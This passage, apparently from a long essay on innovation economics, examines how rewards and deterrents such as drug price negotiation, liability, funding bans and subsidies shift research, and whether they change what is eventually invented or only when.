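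The 8.0 per cent is also doubtful because Philipson and colleagues' model assumes that a drug earns nothing from Medicare after its nine years, whereas Medicare actually keeps paying for it at a lower price. The first ten negotiated prices averaged about 22 per cent below what Medicare's drug plans had been paying, according to the think tank FREOPP's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* (2025). Before counting new uses, Philipson and colleagues put the loss at 4.2 per cent of American revenue. If Medicare paid 22 per cent less after year nine instead of nothing, that loss would be about 0.9 per cent. Later negotiations may produce deeper cuts, but a complete loss of Medicare revenue is unrealistic.

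FREOPP estimates that the first ten negotiated prices will lead the companies affected to develop only 0.62 fewer new drugs in total. This estimate measures deterrence too narrowly because it assumes that research falls in proportion to a company's lost sales of existing drugs. A company choosing a project today has to consider the price Medicare may set for the future drug. Medicare will also select many more drugs, including up to 20 a year from 2029. The CBO's projection seems the most plausible of the three, though it depends on a low elasticity and gives little information about new uses.

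A lower price does not always reduce the reward. China's government also negotiates large price cuts, but in return it adds the drugs to public insurance, which greatly increases the number of patients who can afford them. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared trials of drugs the policy covers with trials of vaccines, which it doesn't affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease each year, with stronger effects on more novel drugs. Medicare already covered the drugs it now negotiates over, so American companies get no comparable increase in patients.

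### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the late 1980s, many patients had unexpected problems with artificial jaw joints. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Companies that supplied silicone faced similar lawsuits after a maker of breast implants went bankrupt. Implants brought in only a small part of these suppliers' revenue, so a growing number stopped selling to implant makers rather than risk more lawsuits.

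The withdrawal also affected companies that made heart valves, pacemakers and other implants that had nothing to do with the lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, because patients and doctors had their own reasons to avoid those. After 1990, patenting on the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before then, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. FDA approvals of new implants fell too, so companies weren't just keeping their inventions secret. The version published in 2022 also reports a large fall.

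Galasso and Luo looked for companies moving this research to other devices and concluded that any shift was small, so American research on medical devices as a whole probably shrank. Foreign companies could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States, and their implant patents did not decline as much. This makes a general loss of confidence in implants a less likely cause of the American decline, since it would have affected foreign companies too.

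In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later but did not rise above its normal level. Galasso and Luo doubt that the earlier decline was merely a postponement, because they would expect a burst of delayed patents if inventors had only been waiting for materials. They describe this analysis as illustrative. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused.

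Liability deterred inventors so strongly because it led suppliers to stop selling a material they needed. A large supplier's profit from selling small amounts of polymer to implant makers was trivial compared with the possible damages, so it had little reason to stay in the market. DuPont's own research didn't decline, because its polymers had many other uses. Galasso and Luo found no fall in polymer patents, at DuPont or elsewhere.

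Other studies of liability find that it can encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent a larger share of their revenue on research. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patents declined in states that had made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. A likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. Viscusi and Moore's result is only a correlation, but the malpractice study compares states that changed their laws with states that didn't.

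Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the makers of medical devices themselves. The decline that followed these lawsuits did not spread to other types of device, and the companies patented as much as before. They also found that litigation seems to lead companies to develop safer devices. An implant maker that expects lawsuits can redesign its product, whereas DuPont had no control over what its customers did with its polymer. Liability may therefore redirect research towards safety when the people held liable can reduce the danger, but end research when their only option is to withdraw.

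### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell, which makes them promising for medicine, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on the stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

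The government withdrew money that scientists had expected but not yet received. The Clinton administration invited grant proposals in 2000 but left office before awarding any grants. The field received its first federal money under Bush, but mouse cells had contaminated most of the eligible cell lines, which made them poorly suited to treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early papers on these cells. They compared American authors with foreign ones, both in this field and in RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. RNA interference was also a new and exciting field in the late 1990s, but the policy didn't affect it. If American scientists lost ground to foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the general growth of science abroad can't explain the loss.

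By this measure, American research on embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. Research output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues than for papers by Americans alone. Harvard and other leading universities raised money from private donors, which less famous institutions often could not do.

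Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to the rest of the world, so some of the shortfall may reflect other countries doing more research because of the policy, rather than the United States doing less. There is some evidence that this happened. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working in regenerative medicine described American reluctance as an opportunity for their countries.

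Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. They classed countries such as Britain, China and Israel as permissive and countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy as restrictive. The table compares authorship in this field with authorship in other stem cell research and in RNA interference.

| Authors' country | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
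|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so nearly all the papers in their total came after the American recovery had begun, and a large early shortfall would barely affect it. Their comparison could also miss a lasting loss. An American laboratory made the original breakthrough, so without the policy the United States might have had a larger share of this field than of the others.

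The policy did reduce the research it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, in which the American share of this work fell by about 6 per cent relative to other research on embryonic stem cells. Scientists in permissive countries did more of it, and Americans often worked with them. In general, American stem cell scientists wrote papers with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

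Research also moved within the United States. California, Massachusetts and three other states began funding the field in 2005 and 2006, and by 2007 state governments were providing $250 million a year. From about that time, the number of papers rose sharply in these five states and fell in states that never funded the field. California produced 30 per cent of American papers. The early-funding states already had strong universities, but trends in the groups of states had been similar until then, which suggests the money mattered.

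Furman and colleagues also expected some scientists to switch to adult or animal stem cells, which federal grants still covered. They thought this so likely that they rejected other stem cell research as their main comparison group. If many scientists switched, Vakili and colleagues' comparison with other stem cells would overstate the policy's effect. Their comparison with RNA interference would not have this problem.

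The restrictive countries' share of papers on embryonic stem cells was less than half their share in the comparison fields, a much larger gap than any in the United States. Most of these countries had made at least some of the research illegal, so scientists there could not get around the restrictions by finding another funder. But Vakili and colleagues also classed countries as restrictive because of their cultural norms, and scientists there may have been less interested in this research anyway. The low share also doesn't mean that the world did less of this research, since scientists elsewhere could do the same experiments.

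### A ban can create a market

A restriction can also increase research on replacements for the restricted product. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments to limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including those in most refrigerators of the time. People still wanted refrigerators, so anyone who invented a safe replacement could expect buyers. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific papers on possible replacements increased strongly after the treaty.

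Shifting research toward replacements is the most attractive form of deterrence, because society keeps what it valued about the old product. But growth in research on replacements doesn't show that research on the old chemicals stopped, or that it would have continued without the treaty. The shift also depends on customers who need a substitute. The implant makers needed one too, but they bought so little polymer that few suppliers had reason to develop a new material for them.

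### Is deterrence weaker than attraction?

The largest deterrent effects are proportionally about as big as the effects of well-known incentives. Reversing the 36 per cent fall in implant patents would take a 56 per cent rise, and the Orphan Drug Act increased trials for rare diseases by an estimated 68 per cent. But we can't tell from these figures whether researchers respond more strongly to losses or to gains. That would require comparing elasticities, and we can't calculate one for the implant patents because nobody knows by what percentage the lawsuits reduced the expected profit from supplying an implant maker.

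Energy prices allow a closer comparison of deterrence and attraction because they both rise and fall, and the evidence on air conditioners and cheap natural gas suggests that inventors respond to both changes. Deterrence therefore seems to be less studied than attraction, but not weaker. The few cases may also overstate its effect, because economists are more likely to study a deterrent that caused an obvious disruption than one that researchers barely noticed. In these cases, the effect depended mostly on whether researchers could get around the deterrent. American implant makers could not easily replace their suppliers, and their research stayed low until the law changed. Stem cell scientists could turn to donors, state governments and foreign colleagues, and those at the best universities had nearly caught up within six years.

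## Do incentives change what is invented, or only when?

Embryonic stem cell research at the best American universities recovered after the loss of federal money, so the loss may have delayed discoveries there without preventing them. A reward could likewise make inventions arrive sooner without increasing their eventual number. Studies of patents and trials can't settle this alone, because a higher count over ten years could mean that inventions came earlier or that there will be more of them in total.

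Suppose a field contains 2,000 possible inventions and engineers make 100 a year. A subsidy raises the pace to 130. After ten years they have made 1,300 inventions instead of 1,000, and an economist who compares the field with an unsubsidised one reports an increase of 30 per cent. But the engineers will make the same 2,000 inventions either way, in about 15 years with the subsidy or 20 without it. If the field had no limit, the extra 300 inventions would be a lasting gain, but the economist's ten years of data would look the same.

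The years after an incentive ends are more informative. If the incentive only brought inventions forward, the number of inventions should fall below normal, because inventors have already used their next ideas. If there is path dependence, as there seems to be among carmakers, the number should stay above normal. Few studies follow a field long enough to tell. Implant patents did not surge after Congress protected suppliers, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than delayed, though inventors may have made the missing devices at an ordinary pace over the following decades.

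### The case that only the timing changes

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls the general form of this idea the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. On this view, funding can bring some capabilities sooner, but the neglected ones arrive too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

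Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible but so difficult that people never reach it. Or people might be able to develop the one technology that would provide it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. Incentives could cause only the second kind of failure. The conjecture also leaves a good deal of room for choice, since people may not use a capability they obtain, and different histories could produce quite different machines.

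One reason to believe the conjecture is that a technology needs only one developer. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that well-meaning people make mistakes, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one goes ahead with a harmful project. Suppose 100 laboratories independently consider a technique that would do more harm than good, and each has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to develop it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

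Sandberg also considers the objection that there must be fairly simple machines nobody will ever build, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. He finds this uninteresting, since what matters is whether a civilisation could obtain a capability if it wanted to. That answer weakens the conjecture more than he acknowledges. If people obtain only the capabilities that somebody wants, a change in what people want can affect which ones they obtain. (Sandberg does add that the desire may belong to a single person or a small group.)

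The sociologist Robert Merton provided the best-known evidence that discoveries are inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he examined what he called multiples, discoveries that several scientists make independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton thought multiples showed that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

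Merton went further and held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", a phrase quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, when only one person made a discovery, it was because they forestalled others who would have made it later. On this view, if Darwin had not published, someone else would have. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again without knowing of his work.

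The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defend a much stronger version. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream that obstacles can delay but not keep from reaching the valley. For example, they note that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same method of making aluminium in 1886. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, the concept of zero, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies, although their societies had been separate for over 10,000 years.

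Barnett and colleagues accept that some technologies are easy to restrain, such as nuclear power, which countries can do without because coal, gas and hydropower do the same job at a similar cost. They regard nuclear weapons as the better test, because nothing else provides comparable destructive power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. They therefore claim that bans may delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but can't prevent it.

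### Drago's reply

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls this view a doctrine of predestination. He accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people at a given level of development can choose which of the available ones to pursue first. For example, they don't need better arrows to make better shields. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Drago co-founded a company whose AI products are meant to help workers rather than replace them, and Mechanize used its essay to recruit engineers.

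His best historical example also comes from the Aztecs. They put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows without draught animals. The Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. A society can therefore leave a useful idea unused for centuries. This is good evidence against the claim that similar problems always produce similar technologies, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, because the Aztecs did have the basic idea of the wheel.

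Drago's modern examples are the space programme, renewable energy and AI itself. He notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no financial return. Governments and donors paid for these technologies before they were profitable, and he thinks the money brought them forward by decades. Sandberg similarly estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, though he warns that both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

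If incentives can speed up invention this much, the order of invention isn't fixed, because a field that gains twenty years can overtake one that gains none. Drago is right to reject that part of the Mechanize argument. But these examples only show technologies arriving sooner. They don't test the claim that everything important arrives eventually, because none involves a capability that the world has permanently gone without.

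Drago also objects that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong, because they can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. For example, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and according to Sandberg interest in them has remained low, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle. A determinist can answer that soldiers have plenty of other weapons. That may well be true, but it would be more convincing if someone had said it before the ban succeeded.

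Even people who broadly share the determinists' view of history can think the path to an outcome matters. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, a self-described technodeterminist, replies that although water flows down to the ocean, plenty of it is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. In keller's view, Britain's larger colonies were all going to become independent, but Canada did so gradually, while India's independence led to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

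### What simultaneous inventions can show

Hall and Héroult independently discovered the same way to make aluminium in the same decade, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Aluminium was expensive in both places, and electric generators had recently made large currents affordable. The double discovery shows that either man was replaceable, but the reward may still have mattered, since both of them faced it. If high prices induce inventions, we should expect several people to respond to the same price with the same idea.

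Merton argued that discovery becomes nearly inevitable when enough investigators attend to a problem, and he listed social needs among the things that attract their attention. The studies of energy prices and drug markets measure how strongly rewards attract it too. Multiple discovery and induced innovation are therefore compatible, and a scientist can be replaceable in a field that would shrink without its funding.

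Lists of multiples are also a selected sample. They contain discoveries that people made at least twice and omit any that nobody made at all. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to do better with citation records covering more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that had displaced an earlier one, using the measure

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

Here N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N₂ is the number that cite both, and N₃ is the number that cite only the references. A paper with counts of 80, 20 and 100 scores 0.3, which suggests that readers no longer need its predecessors. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers that scored above 0.2 and had at least 100 citations. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reformulated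 Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in 1936 and 1937.

Under Merton's model, the number of discoverers would cluster around an average. Li and colleagues found instead that a few predecessors had very many successors and most had few. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, while funding and institutions affect how and when they happen. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and a database of publications omits breakthroughs that nobody made.

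Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several attempts to measure how often scientists duplicate an ordinary piece of research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology, where laboratories register nearly every protein structure before publication, found that several teams had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of American patent applications.

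Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist abandoned an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. Most papers would therefore have no replacement within 20 years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, though it could rise as researchers learn more about related topics or fall as they lose interest.

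Important ideas attract many more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related structures received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and teams tended to compete for the proteins that looked most likely to earn citations. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that people would rediscover the central ideas of human knowledge if they were lost, but not many of the minor ones. The discoveries least likely to be made again are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

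### How long is "eventually"?

*Progression of the Inevitable* argues for inevitability but accepts that convincing proof would require running history more than once. The closest substitutes are wars and political divisions that separated researchers. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level, and the subjects of the two sides' papers became less similar. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had hardly explored. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described asking a Soviet colleague about a problem that Diaconis had failed to solve for 20 years, and learning that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

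These cases, which Clancy also describes, show that separate groups of capable scientists can miss each other's discoveries for decades, but not that either group would have missed them forever. The opening of the Soviet Union also didn't obviously transform the quality of mathematics elsewhere, perhaps because the most important ideas had already spread between the two sides or because both had found them.

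Two people who agree on the rate of rediscovery can disagree about whether an abandoned idea is lost. Somebody planning for the next two decades would call the loss lasting, while somebody with Bostrom's longer horizon would call it a delay. If the chance of rediscovery is 2.5 per cent a year, the idea has a 60 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years but only an 8 per cent chance for a century.

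Incentives affect the chance that an idea is discovered in a given year. Suppose a deterrent cuts the chance of discovering an important idea from 10 to 5 per cent a year. The chance that nobody has found it after 20 years rises from 12 to 36 per cent. After 100 years, that chance is below 1 per cent with or without the deterrent.

A prediction that an invention is inevitable therefore can't be tested without a deadline, and it should also specify precisely which capability it means. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s that workshops of his time could probably have built, but engineers completed most of it only in 1991. If the prediction is about his particular machine, this delay of well over 150 years contradicts the claim that inventions quickly follow once their prerequisites exist. But electronic computers had provided automatic calculation decades before 1991,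 by an indirect route of the kind Bostrom describes, so a prediction about that broader capability would have been met much sooner.

### How a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) makes the theoretical case for lasting change. In its model, an economy produces goods with a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. A fixed number of scientists choose which input to improve, and each improvement builds on earlier work on the same input. The dirty technology starts out more advanced.

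If the two inputs are good substitutes, scientists earn more by improving whichever is already better, because producers buy more of it. Leaving aside differences in how difficult the research is, and the effect of the current year's own discoveries, the relationship is

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (C / D)^[(1 − α)(ε − 1)]

C and D are the productivities of clean and dirty technology, ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, and α is the share of machines in production costs.

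For example, if α is one-third and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research then earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies the reward for clean research by more than 2.5 moves them all to clean technology. If they improve it by 5 per cent a year while dirty technology does not improve, clean technology catches up in a little over 14 years. After that, clean research earns more even without the subsidy, so the government can end it.

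If the government stops after five years, clean technology is still behind and the scientists go back to their old work. This is consistent with Myers's finding that the effect of targeted NIH grants faded after four to five years. The result also depends on the inputs being substitutes. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative and scientists always return to whichever technology has fallen behind.

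Even a permanent change in research doesn't guarantee less pollution. Progress in clean technology makes the economy richer, which can raise demand for dirty inputs. In the model, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster only if the elasticity of substitution, ε, is at least 1 / (1 − α), which is 1.5 here, and the environment is still in good enough condition when the subsidy begins. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, estimated an elasticity of about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries, which would meet the first condition.

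The model's assumptions make path dependence stronger than it probably is. Scientists in the model never run short of good ideas, while Popp found that energy research becomes less productive as people do more of it. In the model, knowledge also stays within its own field, so a new material or a better computer can't help both technologies. Diminishing returns would push some researchers back towards the neglected field, and shared knowledge would keep that field from falling far behind.

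The model is compatible with the completion conjecture, even though improvements to dirty technology that scientists would otherwise have made never appear. Bostrom's conjecture concerns the capabilities people obtain. In the model, people still get their electricity, and incentives change only which of two technologies provides it. The model formalizes the exception that Barnett and colleagues already allow for technologies with close substitutes. A society can leave a better coal plant uninvented because solar panels also produce power. The model gives no reason to expect the same of a weapon that people want for its destructive power, unless something else serves their purpose just as well.

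### Did policy change the future of solar power?

Solar power is the obvious test, because governments supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever sold has doubled, a pattern that Sandberg describes as typical of manufactured goods. Makers gain experience, build larger factories and improve their designs. Cheaper panels also sell better, so the pattern doesn't by itself show how much sales lowered the price.

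Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimated how much each cause, such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and larger factories, contributed to the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. That share includes the effects of private research and economies of scale that the larger market made possible, so it depends on the assumption that the market would have grown little without those policies. Publicly funded research accounts for much of the remainder, so governments' total contribution is larger.

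This is good evidence that policy made solar panels much cheaper by 2012, but it doesn't show whether they would have become equally cheap later without it. If the price falls 20 per cent with each doubling of total sales, a 90 per cent fall takes slightly more than ten doublings. That is about 21 years if total sales double every two years, and about 52 if they double every five. On these figures, a smaller market would have delayed cheap solar power by about three decades without preventing it.

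The delay could have been much longer if the market had stopped growing. Satellites and remote buildings needed solar panels even at high prices, but their number was limited. Once they had panels, manufacturers might have had no more buyers until the price fell further, and the price might not have fallen without more sales. Subsidies got the industry past that point. Advances in electronics and materials could eventually have done the same, and the completion conjecture relies on this kind of indirect route.

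Drago treats renewable energy as proof that societies can steer technology, but he overstates how much electricity it provides. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and the largest part of that came from hydropower, which is much older than climate policy. His figure of close to half is nearer to their share of generating capacity. His claim that solar power now competes on cost is better supported. Manufacturers will still know how to make cheap panels if subsidies end, so this gain should last even if governments turn against the industry.

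There is less evidence that the subsidies permanently redirected research. Companies kept improving fossil fuel technology and developed the drilling methods behind the shale gas boom. American clean innovation also fell during the 2010s, even as solar panels became cheaper. Solar power supports the claim that a temporary push can make a technology permanently competitive, but offers little support for the model's stronger prediction that research on the rival technology will stop.

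### Why the order matters even if everything arrives

Delaying a hazardous technology can be very valuable, because it gives protective technologies a chance to arrive first. Even if they don't, Bostrom argues, a shorter gap between the hazard and the protection leaves less time for something to go wrong. The world may also be better organised to cope with a hazard that arrives later. Timing matters for beneficial technologies too. The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine was worthwhile if it saved children who would have died waiting, even though two of the vaccines were already in late development.

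Sandberg imagines histories in which a different order of inventions would have helped. If Europeans had discovered vaccines before they began crossing the oceans, they might have spared the Americas much of the disease they brought. He sees no strong reason why the voyages had to come first, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose a hazardous technology and a technology that fully protects against it each have a constant arrival rate of 10 per cent a year. The average wait for each is ten years, and either is equally likely to come first. A deterrent then cuts the hazard's rate by 30 per cent, to 7 per cent a year, and a subsidy raises the protection's rate by 50 per cent, to 15 per cent. If h is the hazard's rate and p the protection's, then

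average wait for the hazard = 1 / h

chance that protection comes first = p / (p + h)

average time with the hazard but no protection = [h / (p + h)] × (1 / p)

| | Average wait for the hazard | Chance that protection comes first | Average unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 10 years | 50% | 5.0 years |
| Deterrent only | 14.3 years | 59% | 4.1 years |
| Subsidy only | 10 years | 60% | 2.7 years |
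| Both | 14.3 years | 68% | 2.1 years |

With both measures, the chance that the hazard arrives within 50 years falls only from 99 per cent to 97 per cent, but the average unprotected time falls by more than half. If each unprotected year carries about a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens falls from about 4.5 per cent to 2 per cent.

In this example the subsidy reduces the unprotected time more than the deterrent does. Both make it more likely that protection comes first, but the subsidy also shortens the wait for protection when the hazard comes first. The subsidy's advantage depends partly on the sizes chosen for the two measures. It would also shrink if protective research helped people develop the hazard, as work on vaccines might teach them how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the subsidy raised both rates to 15 per cent, the hazard would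 arrive after 6.7 years on average, and the chance that protection came first would return to 50 per cent. The average unprotected time would be 3.3 years, still less than without the subsidy.

People who work on dangerous technologies sometimes say that someone else would develop them anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work doesn't affect when a discovery happens is wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason. If the work does affect the timing, even one month can matter when every unprotected month carries a serious risk. The same objection applies to Barnett and colleagues, who urge engineers to help them hasten a future they say is already fixed.

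A better order of invention helps only if protection is achievable. Bostrom warns that some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the corresponding weapons, and that in some cases the attacker may keep the advantage however far technology advances. If protection never arrives, the deterrent in the example delays the danger by 4.3 years on average, and the subsidy achieves nothing.

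## Could incentives of this size keep research away from hazardous capabilities?

Incentives as strong as the ones economists have measured could slow research on a hazardous capability, but they probably couldn't prevent harm where a single success is enough to cause it. They should work best when the research depends on one funder and is clearly defined, and when people have a safer way to get what they want. Nobody seems to have measured an elasticity for dangerous biology or AI, so any answer for these fields is an inference from energy and medicine.

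### What it would take to halve a field

As an illustration, suppose that a field's output responds to its revenue with the same elasticity, ε, however large the change. To bring output down to a fraction f of its old level, a government would have to cut revenue by the fraction

1 − f^(1/ε)

The table applies this formula to elasticities like those in the research on drugs.

| Elasticity | Estimate it resembles | Revenue cut that halves output | Revenue cut that removes nine-tenths of output |
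|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues, world revenue | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | CBO, expected profits | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | Acemoglu and Linn, actual market | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | Acemoglu and Linn, potential market | 16% | 44% |

The last row is a misleading guide to policy because a tax or price cut changes actual revenue rather than the number of potential customers.

Extrapolating this far is unsafe in any case, because most of the estimates come from much smaller changes, and many come from markets that grew. A company with high fixed costs may close a laboratory long before its revenue falls by 95 per cent, just as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers once the possible damages outweighed a small profit. Other researchers would carry on with no revenue, because they are curious or because an army pays them. The formula covers neither case, since its output shrinks smoothly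 and reaches zero only when revenue does. Many of the estimates also compare one class of drug with another, so they partly measure how easily companies move money between neighbouring projects, which is easier than closing down every project of a certain kind.

Halving the number of laboratories in a field would also do little to prevent a harm that any one of them could cause. In the earlier example, 100 laboratories each had a 3 per cent chance of wrongly developing a harmful technique, so there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one would. With 50 laboratories the chance is still 78 per cent, and with ten it is 26 per cent. The laboratories that remain may also be the least cautious, because those most worried about the danger have an extra reason to leave when the financial rewards fall.

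Bostrom thinks that if a new technology let individuals cause mass destruction, halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people a catastrophe would require. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a capability could take anywhere from one to 1,000 units of research to reach, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the amount of research in a given period then lowers the chance of reaching the capability in that period by about 10 percentage points. If the range runs from one unit to a million, the chance falls by only 5 points. A reduction that small can still be valuable if it gives protective technologies time to arrive.

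### Does anybody know what to discourage?

A tax or a funding ban can steer research away from hazardous capabilities only if policymakers know which research to discourage. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He admits that differential technological development makes little sense in this picture, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise.

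He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, joining some of them with elastic bands, and making the urn a long tube, so that certain balls have to come out before others. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors scrambling for gold, glory and citations.

If there are early clues that a line of research is dangerous, a government can discourage it before anyone completes it. A government can also hold back a hazardous technology by holding back something it depends on. Subsidies carry a risk, however, because advancing a useful technology may also advance a dangerous one. Bostrom would think twice about speeding up DNA synthesis machines, for example, since they could make bioweapons easier to develop. An incentive that redirects only some researchers also leaves the others free to pursue the hazardous technology.

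In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom largely neglects the possibility of looking inside the urn. Ćirković wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to car repair, which a mechanic can do with only a rough idea of what the parts do. He argues that technology should be easier to map than art or abstract science because engineers develop it in steps they can explain.

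A critic could reply that if nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge must be faint. Ćirković answers that experts have often called things impossible that soon became routine, as when Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. But Wright knew as much about aircraft as anyone, so his mistake is also a reason to doubt that experts could map which technologies will grow out of existing knowledge. Still, a funder only needs to recognise a few dangerous lines of research some years ahead. The warning has to come early because incentives work slowly. In Popp's energy data, half of a price rise's eventual effect on patents took four years to appear.

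Nielsen (2023) suggests in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people may recognize a hazardous capability too late to steer research away from it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires don't normally occur there because carbon dioxide puts them out. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little oxygen might start a fire that consumed everything in its path. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood this chemistry, and from then on anyone could start the fire. To prevent it, they would have had to discourage chemistry in general.

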